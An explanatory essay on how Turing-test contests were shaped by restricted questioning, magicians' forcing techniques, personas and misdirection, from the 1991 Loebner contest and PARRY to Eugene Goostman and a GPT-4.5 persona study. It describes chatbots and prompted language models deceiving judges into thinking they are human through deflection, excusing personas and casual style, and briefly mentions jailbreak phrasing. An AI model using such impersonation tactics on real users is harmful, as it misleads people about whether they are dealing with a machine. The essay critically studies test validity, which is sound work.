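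The rule against trickery was also hard to apply. The committee and the referees tried allowing only what you might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, DC, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. Asking whether Washington had any dogs sounded odd, though asking whether it had many sounded better. Asking about marmosets was strange unless the judge placed them in the Washington zoo, and one referee thought that question was no longer about the city.

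The committee also couldn't keep the topics apart. A judge asked Clay why people had called Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees behind her worried about whether this was still Shakespeare, she typed "His brooding" and changed the subject back. Shieber's explanation is that the committee confused a domain with a task. Finance is a domain, and withdrawing money from an account is a task. A machine that multiplies only even numbers is no easier to build than one that multiplies any numbers, and a program that really conversed about Shakespeare would need most of what it takes to converse about anything. The rules therefore mostly protected programs that didn't try to understand their topics.

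Restricted tests also affect what people build. Shieber saw this in the Message Understanding Conferences, annual language-processing competitions sponsored by the US military research agency DARPA. Although the organisers had put years of work into the tests, entrants moved steadily from sophisticated language processing toward keyword-spotting and template-matching, because engineering for a narrow test improved their scores.

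### The line on the form

The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human and at least two were programs. While there were four humans, a judge who thought Clay was a machine but recognised the other three could draw the line above Clay and make only one mistake. With only two humans left, a judge who rejected Clay had just one human to put above the line, and had to promote a program to reach the minimum. A judge who called a program human, however, did not have to call any human a machine. Shieber thought that the two-human minimum might account for one or two of the eight errors.

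Epstein replied that two of the ten judges had drawn the line after a single witness in spite of the instructions. Three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the humans. He added that two judges had mistaken a human for a program, and that in only two cases could the instructions have forced a judge to call a program human. (His count of two sits awkwardly with Shieber's report that Clay alone was the subject of three such mistakes.)

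Shieber called the number of mistakes about humans irrelevant and found it hardly gratifying that some judges had ignored the instructions. He attributed the high ranking of Weintraub's program to its unfalsifiable topic and said that the two forced cases illustrated exactly the point he was making.

They hardly disagree on the numbers, since both allow that the form could have caused about two errors out of eight. Epstein's best argument is about ranking. A judge who ranks a program above a human has made a mistake before drawing any line between humans and programs, so the line cannot explain that mistake. But this only moves the blame from the form to the rules about conversation, which the committee also set.

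### Dennett's warning about unspoken restrictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had warned about this kind of test six years earlier, in *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), an essay first published in 1985. According to *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary sent to a mailing list for AI researchers, the essay concludes that Turing's unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. In Dennett's view, "tacit restrictions on the lines of questioning of the judges" weaken a test and often lead people to overestimate existing systems drastically.

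Dennett's example was CYRUS, a program that Janet Kolodner wrote at Yale. It stored episodes from the lives of two American secretaries of state, Cyrus Vance and Edmund Muskie, integrated new events with them, and answered questions about them. Kolodner chose Vance partly because he was in the news often enough to provide plenty of material, but did few enough kinds of things that she could specify the program's initial memory in advance. Someone who asked about his meetings and journeys could easily be impressed. But when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, CYRUS could not answer yes or no, although it handled similar questions easily.

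Nobody had banned that question, but visitors at a demonstration tend to ask the kinds of questions the system seems designed for, and its successes on those are little evidence of how it would handle closely related ones. A tacit restriction like this is worse in one way than the Boston rules, which anyone could read and object to. The Boston rules were also partly tacit, though, because judges had to guess what a stranger on an aeroplane would find natural.

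Dennett went on to head the prize committee and later described the Loebner contest in a foreword as a cut-down version of Turing's test. He told Shieber that it would teach people little about AI for a long time, but might meanwhile teach them something about social psychology. Shieber doubted even this, since nobody had designed the contest as a controlled experiment. His objection applies to any use of the 1991 results as evidence about judges. No judge talked to Weintraub's program without the restrictions, so there are no unrestricted results to compare with the five errors.

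### What happened when the rules opened

From 1995 the organisers let judges talk about anything, and the judges kept exposing the programs with simple questions. De Aenlle (2001), in *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, reported another failure at the 2001 contest, held at the Science Museum in London, although according to other accounts, the program ALICE convinced one judge.

Some entrants complained that judges who knew what they were testing asked "trick" questions, which Turing supposedly never intended (Techdirt, *Why Turing Testers Hate The Loebner Prize*, 2001). The complaint is wrong about Turing, whose interrogator knows from the start that there is a deceiver to find. But it is good evidence of how much the old rule had helped the programs.

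By 2007 Loebner was screening entries himself with questions such as what a hammer is for, or whether a train is faster than a plane. A child can answer these questions, but in 1991 a judge could not have asked them of a program whose topic was dry martinis.

Time also limits what judges can ask, and the organisers changed it repeatedly. In 2003 judges had five minutes with each witness. From 2004 to 2007 they had more than twenty minutes with each pair. In 2008 they had five minutes for two simultaneous conversations, or about two and a half minutes each. That year's winner, Elbot, convinced three of its twelve judges that it was human, close to the 30% that people had come to treat as a pass mark. In 2010 the organisers extended the time to 25 minutes.

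The programs, the judges and the scoring changed along with the rules, so these results can't establish that programs did well because questions were few or badly because they were many. Ten or twelve judges are also too few to estimate a program's success rate reliably. The contest kept its traditional format until 2018. In 2019 the organisers dropped the human witnesses and told the public that every partner was a program. The prize then lapsed without anyone having won the $100,000.

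### Forcing a choice

Magicians also restrict people's choices, and they have good reason to hide it. In *A Psychologically Based Taxonomy of Magicians’ Forcing Techniques*, Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn count a technique as forcing only if the spectator stays unaware of the influence. A sales pitch does not qualify, because the customer can see what the seller wants.

In a decision force, the magician influences what the spectator decides. For example, when a magician lays four cards in a row and asks a right-handed person to touch one, about 60% of people touch the third from their left, which is the easiest to reach. Other decision forces remove options without seeming to. The magician may ask for a two-digit number between 10 and 50 with both digits odd and different from each other. Only eight numbers qualify (13, 15, 17, 19, 31, 35, 37 and 39), although the choice seems to be among about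 forty, and most people think of 37. Decision forces can fail, so a careful performer keeps another ending ready.

In one old decision force, the magician chooses and arranges five cards so that a spectator who tries to resist the magician's influence will pick the four of hearts. In unpublished experiments that Pailhès and colleagues describe, 41% of people took that card after just a warning not to let themselves be influenced. When the magician used the original patter, which includes remarks meant to make the other cards look suspicious, only 13% did.

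In an outcome force, the spectator decides freely and the decision makes no difference. A simple example is a deck in which all the cards are the same. Another uses arithmetic. The spectator thinks of a number, doubles it, adds 10, halves the result and subtracts the original number. Whatever number n the spectator began with, the answer is

(2n + 10)/2 − n = 5

Other outcome forces depend on the spectator's memory. In the Criss-Cross force, the spectator cuts the deck, and the magician lays the bottom half across the top half and talks for a moment. The magician then lifts the upper packet and invites the spectator to take "your card" from the top of the lower one. This was the top card of the deck before the cut, but most people remember having cut to it.

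### Equivoque, the magician's choice

Equivoque is an outcome force that relies on ambiguous words. In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn report what they describe as the first scientific tests of it. Four cards lie face down, and the experimenter wants the participant to end up with the third from the left. She asks the participant to touch two cards. If the target is one of them, she removes the other two, and if it isn't, she removes the touched pair. She then asks the participant to touch one of the remaining two cards, and removes whichever is not the target.

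| First touch | Experimenter's response | Second touch | Experimenter's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards including the target | Keeps the touched cards | The target | Keeps the touched card |
| Two cards including the target | Keeps the touched cards | The other card | Removes the touched card |
| Two cards without the target | Removes the touched cards | The target | Keeps the touched card |
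| Two cards without the target | Removes the touched cards | The other card | Removes the touched card |

Every route ends with the target alone on the table. The trick happens in full view, with no sleight of hand, and depends on the word "touch". If the experimenter had said "choose", she could hardly have thrown the chosen cards away, but a touch can mean either "I want this" or "take this away", and she decides which after seeing which cards were touched. Three of the six possible pairs contain the target, so if people touched cards at random, each route would occur a quarter of the time. Half of all participants would then see the experimenter treat a touch one way and, moments later, the opposite way.

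In the first experiment, 101 people at a café on a London university campus took part in what they knew was a study of decision-making and magic tricks. The researchers excluded four because of procedural errors. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how free they had felt to touch the cards they wanted (80 on average) and how much their choices had affected which card they ended up with (53 on average). The experimenter then revealed a written prediction naming the card. No participant said they had seen through the method, and those who weren't surprised tended to turn over the other cards to check whether they were all the same.

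Participants were right to rate their freedom highly, because nobody influenced which cards they touched. But they overrated their impact, for which the correct rating was zero. They also gave the wrong reason for their middling impact rating. They typically said that choosing among four cards could not make much difference, and did not mention that the experimenter had removed the cards.

In a second experiment, 50 people went through the procedure three times in a row. Magicians traditionally avoid repeating a trick, and repetition does make tricks that rely on misdirecting attention much less effective. In this experiment, however, the rating for impact did not fall significantly over the three rounds, and nobody worked out the method. The rating for freedom did fall, which the researchers tentatively attributed to a vague sense among participants that something outside their control was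 leading them to the same place.

The third experiment is the most informative because it had a comparison group. The cards now named four holiday destinations, and all 84 participants ended up with Paris. The experimenter used equivoque on 40 of them. She told the other 44 at the start that they would get Paris, then had them touch destinations anyway.

| Average rating (0 to 100) | Equivoque | Told in advance |
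|---|---|---|
| Freedom to touch the destinations they wanted | 87.1 | 76.1 |
| Impact of their choices on the final destination | 61.8 | 44.3 |

People in the equivoque group rated the impact of their choices at 62 out of 100, significantly higher than the 44 given by people who had heard the outcome in advance. The effect of equivoque is therefore the difference, about 17 points. Equivoque also did not make people like Paris more.

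Some evidence suggests that people notice the inconsistency when they care about the result. Equivoque participants rated how far they agreed that they had chosen the destination themselves. Their ratings averaged 75 if the experimenter had treated their touches consistently and 45 if she had not. However, the consistent group included people who touched Paris both times, and many of them may have wanted Paris. In the first experiment, where the cards meant nothing to participants, consistency made no significant difference to their sense of impact.

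### Replies that fit any question

Chatbot builders use methods that work much like an outcome force. Richard Wallace, who wrote ALICE and won the Loebner Prize three times, described one of ELIZA's templates in Slashdot's *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 2*. Whether the user types "I need some" help, money, food, water, love or time, the program asks what it would mean to the user to get some. As with the magician's arithmetic, the person can enter anything and the procedure still works. The user experiences the question as an answer to their own remark.

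This is why Weintraub's first suggestion was good. To find out whether a choice affects an outcome, a judge has to make a choice that should change it. If the judge types "I need some glorp", a person should be puzzled, but a program following that rule would reply with its usual question. Gibberish therefore tests whether the content of the judge's message matters, but the committee had banned it as trickery.

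A program can also take over the choice of subject, as ELIZA did when it went back to an earlier topic. Bruce Wilcox, who won the prize four times, went further in ChatScript, the language he wrote his programs in. Its rules include responders, which react to the user's questions and statements, gambits, which are remarks for the program to volunteer, and rejoinders, which deal with the likely answers. A gambit is closer to a decision force. Once the program has asked whether you like meat, you will probably say something about meat, and its author can prepare for that. Answering also uses up a turn in which the judge could have asked a question, which matters a good deal in a conversation of six exchanges.

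Weintraub also suggested repeating a question, but a known countermeasure was to vary the answers. Michael Mauldin's program Julia, which ran in TinyMUDs (shared text-based worlds on computer networks), did this. *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (Mauldin, 1994) describes Julia's four years of development, which depended heavily on constant contact with people in those worlds, and its results in the first three Loebner contests. *What's an Agent, Anyway?* by Foner gives an example in which a user asked Julia three times who "Fuzzy", Mauldin's nickname, was. Julia first answered that he was its Amway representative, then that it didn't know and just followed him around, and finally that he was the world's third greatest hacker. Although Julia's method of reading a question was barely more complicated than ELIZA's, a judge looking for mechanical repetition would not have found it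 in these answers.

Restricted topics were also useful for the same program. *What's an Agent, Anyway?* quotes Mauldin's announcement that Julia would enter that year's contest on the subject of hockey, after competing in "Small Talk" the year before, though it could also handle general chat.

### Open rules and covert forces

These conversational tricks are fairly similar to forcing, because the judge doesn't know that other inputs would have produced the same reply. They are less reliable than equivoque, which always ends with the right card because the magician watches and adapts. Weintraub's program failed to convince half its judges.

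The comparison is weaker for the contest rules because a force has to be covert. Pailhès and colleagues note in their taxonomy that the magical effect typically disappears once spectators realise that someone has influenced their decision. The judges in Boston, by contrast, knew that they had to keep to the topic and avoid tricks, and referees stood nearby to explain the details. A judge who knows about a restriction can allow for it, for instance by treating "I found nothing wrong" as weak evidence when the best ways of finding something wrong were forbidden.

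Unlike the judges, people who only read about the verdict may not know that some questions were off limits, because a headline about a computer fooling half a panel leaves that out. In a similar magic trick, the performer secretly tells a volunteer which card to pick, and only the audience thinks the choice is free. Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn don't classify this trick as forcing, because the volunteer is under no illusion. The 1991 contest resembles it more than it resembles equivoque.

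Judges who are told about a restriction may forget it by the time they give their verdict, as an unplanned finding from the Paris experiment suggests. The experimenter told 44 people at the outset that they would get Paris, but 11 of them did not remember this a few minutes later. Those 11 were very surprised by the prediction (91 out of 100), and they agreed slightly more than the equivoque group did that they had chosen the destination themselves, although only one of them had touched Paris in the final round. Eleven is a small number, and the wording of the prediction, "You will choose Paris", may have distorted their memory.

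## Personas that excuse mistakes

Judges can misread answers even when they may ask anything. A wrong or evasive answer exposes a machine only if the judge has no better explanation for it, and a persona provides one. Judges expect some ignorance, odd grammar or evasion from a child, a foreigner or a psychiatric patient, so they have little reason to look for another cause. The winner of the 1991 contest got this protection from its whimsical topic, while other programs have got it from a persona.

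### False solutions

Magicians use the term "false solution" for a wrong explanation that they plant on purpose, like the egg under the arm in the Egg Bag trick. Thomas and Didierjean (2016), in *Magicians fix your mind*, tested whether such a suggestion keeps people from finding the real solution. Participants chose one of six face-down cards, and the magician revealed that he had predicted their choice. The secret was that all six cards were the same. Before the trick, the experimenters told some participants that the magician could influence their choice with his gestures, an unlikely explanation. These participants found the secret less often than people who had only watched the trick, even when the experimenters invited them to look for another solution.

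Accounts differ on how persistent the effect was. De Lucas and Duñabeitia write that 80% of participants still found no alternative to an explanation that the experimenters had already ruled out. Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn write in *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?* that participants had only been asked what else the answer could be if their first one was wrong. Once the experimenters explicitly ruled out the gestures, most participants found the real secret. Two of the three ran the original experiment, so their version is safer to rely on. It implies that an unlikely false solution keeps people from the real one only as long as it remains possible.

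The three researchers then tried a more obvious false solution. One of them performed a card trick live for 120 students, one at a time. He placed the queen of clubs on top of the deck, turned it face down, and then pulled out a duplicate he had kept in his back pocket. Each student saw one of three versions, 40 students per version, and then said how they thought the trick worked.

| What the magician did with his left hand before reaching into the pocket | Found the duplicate | Said he hid the card in his hand | Other answer or none |
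|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsily pretended to hide the card in it | 12.5% | 82.5% | 5% |
| Showed that it was empty | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Pretended to hide the card, then showed that it was empty | 60% | 2.5% | 37.5% |

The researchers were mainly interested in the last two rows. Both groups saw an empty hand, but the students who had first suspected the hand found the duplicate less often, by 27.5 percentage points (rough 95% interval 9 to 46). Only one of these students still believed in the hidden card, and ten said they didn't know. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the students gave up the idea of the hand but still assumed that there was only one queen of clubs and that it had somehow travelled to the pocket, which rules out a duplicate.

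A false solution survived disproof here but not in the earlier experiment. In Goldsmiths' *Magic trick study*, Kuhn suggests that people get stuck on a solution because they have made the effort to construct it. The students worked out the hidden card for themselves from the shape of a hand, whereas the earlier participants only heard about the gestures. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the trick used and in how likely the false solution was, so comparing them doesn't test this explanation.

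For judges of chatbots, the first row of the table matters more than the comparison the researchers cared about. During an imitation game, nobody proves to the judge that the witness isn't really a child, so the false solution stays available until the verdict. When it stayed available to the students, only 5 of 40 got past it. The gap between 12.5% and 87.5% isn't necessarily all due to the suggestion, though, because showing an empty hand also removes an explanation that some students would have thought of unprompted.

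Expertise may not help much. Thomas and colleagues describe earlier studies in which chess masters looked for the quickest checkmate. When a position contained both a familiar five-move solution and a shorter unfamiliar one, most of them found only the familiar one, although they easily found the shorter one when it was the only solution. Their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board involved in the familiar solution, even while they claimed to be looking for a better one.

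### Why a mistake can divert suspicion

The tricks in the experiments on false solutions worked, but a chatbot's persona has to explain a failure. The closest experiment in conjuring is about a mind-reading trick that goes slightly wrong. *Too perfect to be good?* (Pailhès, Lee and Kuhn, 2022) tested an old claim among magicians that a flawless trick can give away its method. In the study's video, a magician named the card a volunteer was thinking of. The volunteer was secretly working with him, so he could have been right every time.

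The researchers showed each of 338 people one of three endings. The magician correctly named the nine of diamonds, wrongly named the six of diamonds, or named the six and explained that he must have seen the number upside down in his mind. When the magician made no mistake, people were more likely to suspect, correctly, that the performance was staged. They were more likely to say he was only guessing when he made a mistake and didn't explain it. They liked the version with no mistake best and the one with the unexplained mistake least.

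A magician with an accomplice has no need to get the card wrong, so a wrong card seems to rule out an accomplice. Similarly, a judge who thinks that computers don't make silly errors can take such an error as a sign that a chatbot is human. But only about 9% of the explanations mentioned staging, and the experiment used a single trick. It is evidence that a flaw can divert suspicion, but it does not isolate the effect of excusing the flaw.

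### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist then at Stanford University, built PARRY in the early 1970s as a model of paranoia. It played a 28-year-old post office clerk who bet on horses, had quarrelled with a bookmaker and believed the Mafia was after him. The program kept numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose when the interviewer typed something its rules treated as threatening. These levels affected whether it answered, became hostile or tried to end the conversation. Like ELIZA, it recognised patterns of words. If it recognised nothing, it could reply with suspicion or return to the subject of bookmakers. A psychiatrist would take such a reply as a symptom, though another reader might see that the program had not understood the question.

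After psychiatrists had interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype, Colby mailed pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 other psychiatrists and asked them which was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right (51%). He gave the same test to 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right (48%).

Both results are about what guessing would produce, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The 95% interval for the psychiatrists runs from 36% to 67%, which is consistent with a fair amount of skill. More than half of the psychiatrists never replied. Those who did were reading somebody else's interview, so they could not follow up a suspicious answer to test for understanding. The mailing also had no sensitivity check, such as a transcript from a much cruder program.

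Weizenbaum answered with a parody. In a 1974 letter to a computing journal, he announced a computer model of an autistic patient that never responded, which he said was how such patients behave. His picture of autism was crude, but his logic is hard to fault. If the experimenter may choose a character from whom judges expect no sensible answers, a machine without any abilities can match it. Specialist knowledge could even help the machine, because a psychiatrist knows better than most people how evasive a paranoid patient can be.

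Colby reasonably argued that a model of an illness should reproduce the failures the illness causes, and that PARRY had to become suspicious at the right moments, not merely go silent. This defends PARRY as the model of paranoia Colby wanted to validate. It doesn't show that the program could hold a conversation, which is what people who cite PARRY as an early success in Turing's game usually want it to show.

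### Eugene Goostman

The most famous persona in the contests was Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig and a father who was a gynaecologist. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began developing the chatbot in Saint Petersburg in 2001. Veselov said that a 13-year-old is "not too old to know everything and not too young to ...". Judges could attribute gaps in the boy's knowledge to his age and mistakes in his English to his nationality.

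Goostman came second in the Loebner contests of 2005 and 2008. In June 2012 it won a larger contest at Bletchley Park, with five programs, 25 hidden humans and 30 judges. The organisers reported that it had convinced 29% of the judges that it was human after five-minute conversations. (No whole number out of 30 gives 29%, so a few verdicts were presumably missing.) Two years later, at the Royal Society in London, it convinced 33% of another 30 judges. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, who organised the event, declared that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. He acknowledged earlier claims, but argued that this contest had independent verification, unrestricted conversations and more simultaneous comparisons than any other.

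Some critics objected that the announcement treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark and that press releases called a chatbot a supercomputer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the method. He thought that the program's wit might well fool an untrained judge, but that anyone who understood how such systems work would soon find the constant deflection obvious and even irritating.

A conversation that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published shortly afterwards supports him. In it, Goostman accompanied almost every failure with a joke, an accusation or a change of subject. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, Goostman said it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. It said that a camel had between two and four legs, maybe three, and gave an ant the same number in almost the same words. In between, it mentioned Chernobyl mutants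 and remarked that Aaronson was supposed to trick it.

But the persona doesn't excuse these answers. A boy from Odesa may not know who presents a British quiz show, but he knows how many legs a camel has. To get past a persona like this, a judge needs to ask questions the character could easily answer. Aaronson had an advantage over the judges at the Royal Society because he knew he was talking to a program and didn't need to give a child the benefit of the doubt.

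The contest results can't establish whether Goostman's persona as a boy from Odesa raised its score, because the program never competed without that persona. To measure a persona's effect, an experimenter has to run the same system with and without it.

### GPT-4.5 with and without a persona

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, did this with two modern language models. They released the results as a preprint in 2025, and the journal PNAS published them in May 2026 with a longer follow-up experiment. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego (average age 21) and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays research participants (average age 39).

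Each participant played eight rounds, four as an interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator had a split screen with a human in one window and a machine in the other, sent the first message to each, and had up to five minutes to question both. Messages could contain at most 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to message length. At the end, the interrogator picked the witness who seemed human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Nobody received feedback between rounds. The 1,023 games analyzed had a median of eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

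Even the prompt without a persona instructed the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions given to human players, recent news and some background that participants would share, such as the pay. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that did best. They then tested these in new games, so choosing the best prompt beforehand did not inflate the win rates, but the results are weak evidence of how well a typical persona would work.

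| Machine | Prolific | Undergraduates | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 185 of 254 (73%) |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% | 47 of 123 (38%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 50 of 141 (35%) |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 31 of 133 (23%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 27 of 125 (22%) |

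A rough 95% interval for the win rate of GPT-4.5 with a persona, p = 185/254, is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/254) = 0.728 ± 0.055

or about 67% to 78%. The formula assumes independent verdicts, which is nearly right here, because each interrogator met this version of GPT-4.5 only once. Some of the human witnesses appeared in more than one of these games, so the true uncertainty may be slightly larger.

Llama's result depends on the weak rule that a machine passes if the judges are not significantly better than chance, but GPT-4.5's does not. Llama won 49 of 108 games among the undergraduates, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 55%.

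The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points, with an interval of roughly 28 to 47, about doubling it. Llama's rose by 18 points. Undergraduates were better interrogators than Prolific workers against every machine, perhaps because they could ask their fellow students about campus life, but they were no less susceptible to the personas. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 41 points with undergraduates and 33 with Prolific workers, and Llama's by about 18 points with both.

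A win rate of 73% is also odd if the aim is to be indistinguishable from a human, because interrogators with no usable difference between GPT-4.5 and the people to go on would have been right half the time. They were right 27% of the time, so reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time. The interrogators were therefore responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. This is a readout failure, much like GPT-4's tendency to pick the longer answer as the human one.

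Jones and Bergen consider the objection that a machine fails a test of indistinguishability if it beats people. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and departs from their idea of a machine. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

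### Fifteen minutes instead of five

A five-minute test favours a machine whose persona might become less convincing in a longer conversation. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment with 205 people from Prolific and 396 games, all of which lasted the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation had 22 messages.

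GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%, with an interval of about 51% to 67%), Llama won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Interrogators still did no better than chance against either modern model. GPT-5 did better than the humans it played against, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

Some evidence suggests that extra time helps the judge. Among Prolific participants, Llama's win rate was 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. In the five-minute experiments, interrogators were also more accurate against Llama in longer games. But the drop in Llama's win rate could easily be due to chance, and within the 15-minute experiment, accuracy did not depend on the number of messages. GPT-5's lower score is weak evidence about the effect of time because GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4.5. The long games also didn't include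 a modern model without a persona, so they can't show whether the persona becomes more or less useful over time.

### What the interrogators asked

The interrogators could ask anything, and mostly made small talk. They asked about things like the witness's day or job in 61% of the five-minute games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the game's interface, in 13%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

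Small talk suits a persona because almost no answer can be shown to be wrong. If a witness claims to have slept until noon and skipped a lecture, the interrogator has nothing to check this against. The rules in Boston had forced judges into small talk, and most interrogators in San Diego chose it themselves.

Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or when they tried a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a message meant to override a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Weintraub had recommended gibberish in 1991 as a way to expose his own program. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that they can easily imitate a human answer.

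Interrogators were not assigned strategies at random, so gibberish and jailbreaks may have appeared effective because skilled interrogators preferred them, and they may not work for everyone. Consistent with this, undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific workers with almost every strategy, although the undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions and the Prolific workers asked more emotional ones. Familiarity with chatbots or with how language models work did not predict accuracy.

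### Excuse or disguise

GPT-4.5's win rate doubled with the persona, which shows that the persona mattered but not that it worked by excusing mistakes. An excuse works when a judge notices something wrong and finds an innocent reason for it. A persona can also keep the judge from noticing anything wrong, because slang and a casual manner hide the polished style that many people associate with AI.

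The interrogators' explanations fit better with the persona working as a disguise than as an excuse for mistakes. They most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a witness's typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said only that they could tell. If the persona had worked mainly by excusing mistakes, one might expect more remarks like "they didn't know, but they're young". However, people's reports about their own verdicts are unreliable, and an effective excuse may never come to mind as a reason.

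People also interpret mistakes differently now than they did in the days of PARRY and Goostman. When people expected computers to be stupid, a program needed a reason for not knowing something. Many people now expect a computer to know everything, so ignorance looks human without any excuse. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won because they made mistakes like a human would, not because of their knowledge. One interrogator in the experiment chose a witness because it had made an error. Pailhès and colleagues similarly found that the mind-reader's wrong card made people less likely to suspect an accomplice.

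One result complicates Bergen's explanation. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so when interrogators noticed that one witness didn't know something, that witness was usually the human. This suggests that the models were not yet very good at feigning ignorance. But the result covers all the machines, including those without a persona, and GPT-4.5 may have differed when it used one.

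ELIZA is the clearest example of a persona excusing mistakes, though the excuse was accidental. Some of the interrogators who took it for a human explained that it was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. In fact, ELIZA was repeating their own words because it had no answer. Like the psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts, these interrogators interpreted a failure to understand as a personality trait.

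Excuses of this sort led interrogators to choose ELIZA over a person 23% of the time. GPT-4.5 was fluent, but without a persona it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Combining the two groups' counts gives 35% against 23%, a difference that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. Interrogators preferred GPT-4.5 to people only when it had a character to play as well as the ability to hold a coherent conversation. Goostman had a character but could not hold a coherent conversation, and it failed to convince two thirds of its judges.

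Jones and Bergen argue more strongly that success depends on ability. In a three-party game, they say, the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it, so superficial tricks can make a model fail but cannot by themselves make it succeed. The claim about failure is well supported, because a model that sounds like a customer-service assistant loses whatever else it can do. But the claim about success is less secure, because if both witnesses answer small talk sensibly, the interrogator has little left to compare except style. A superficial difference may well decide the game then, even though sensible answers are still necessary.

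To find out, an experimenter would have to test the persona's biography and writing style separately. One version of the model could have the shy 19-year-old's biography but write standard prose, and another could use the slang without claiming to be anyone in particular. If the biography alone raised the win rate, especially with interrogators who asked hard questions, that would be good evidence that the persona works by excusing mistakes. Jones and Bergen call for more research into which features of a prompt make a model seem human. Bergen suspects that models are better at appearing human than at working out how to do it, although in the Finnish-language game a persona written by a language model brought the judges close to an even split.

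Differences between experiments can matter as much as a persona. In two earlier three-party studies, judges detected older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen's interrogators detected GPT-4o without a persona in 78% of games and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in 77%. The earlier judges did better against language models than these interrogators did against ELIZA. That gap must come from who judged, how long they had, or how the organisers ran the game, rather than from better machines.

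## Attention drawn to the wrong evidence

A persona can also draw judges' attention to conspicuous features such as slang and missing commas. A judge who focuses on these may miss better evidence in the same answer. Magicians direct attention in a similar way with hands and objects, and psychologists have studied this kind of misdirection more often than any other.

Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) point out in *Extended Goal Recognition* that magicians deceive audiences who expect to be deceived, and that the secret move may happen in plain sight. AI researchers who model deception, by contrast, often assume that it works only on an unsuspecting observer who cannot see everything.

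### The vanishing cigarette

In 2005 Gustav Kuhn and Benjamin Tatler published the first study to track people's eyes during a magic trick. Kuhn performed it live for 20 people, one at a time. *Blinded by magic* (Barnhart and Goldinger, 2014) describes the steps. Kuhn put a cigarette in his mouth, picked up a lighter, and noticed that the cigarette was the wrong way round. While he turned it, he dropped the lighter into his lap. As he opened his hand to show that the lighter had gone, he dropped the cigarette too, and it fell in full view against his dark shirt. He then snapped his fingers and showed that the cigarette had also disappeared.

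Only 2 of the 20 saw the cigarette fall (10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 30%). Kuhn then repeated the trick, and all 20 saw it, though only four looked toward the cigarette as it fell. The rest looked at much the same places as before, usually the hand that had held the lighter. The two people who saw the cigarette the first time had not looked anywhere unusual either. The change seems to have been in covert attention, which shifts without any eye movement.

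*Don't look now* (Tatler and Kuhn, 2007) reports that half the viewers were told to expect a trick, but still followed the magician's gaze and missed the method. *Misdirection in magic* (Kuhn, Tatler and colleagues, 2008), which used a recorded version of the trick, found that people who knew something about its nature detected the method significantly more often. The two experiments differ in other ways, but it is plausible that specific information helps more than a general warning. Judges in an imitation game usually get only the general warning. They know that a machine is present, but not what would give it away.

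Timing could explain part of the eye-movement result. The cigarette was visible for about 140 milliseconds in the live trick, but people need at least 150 milliseconds to prepare and make an eye movement, so nobody could have looked at it in time unless they had already begun to. Barnhart and Goldinger therefore used a slower event. Their magician covered a coin with a napkin and put a second napkin on the other side of a mat. While the magician held up a cup to show that it was empty, a hidden string pulled the coin across the mat, where it was visible for about 550 milliseconds. The researchers stopped the video there and asked where the coin was, so that viewers could not get credit for working out the method afterwards.

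Of the 33 people who saw this video without any preparation, 18 missed the moving coin. Gaze did matter this time, as those who missed the coin spent more of the half-second looking at the cup and less looking at the gap the coin was crossing.

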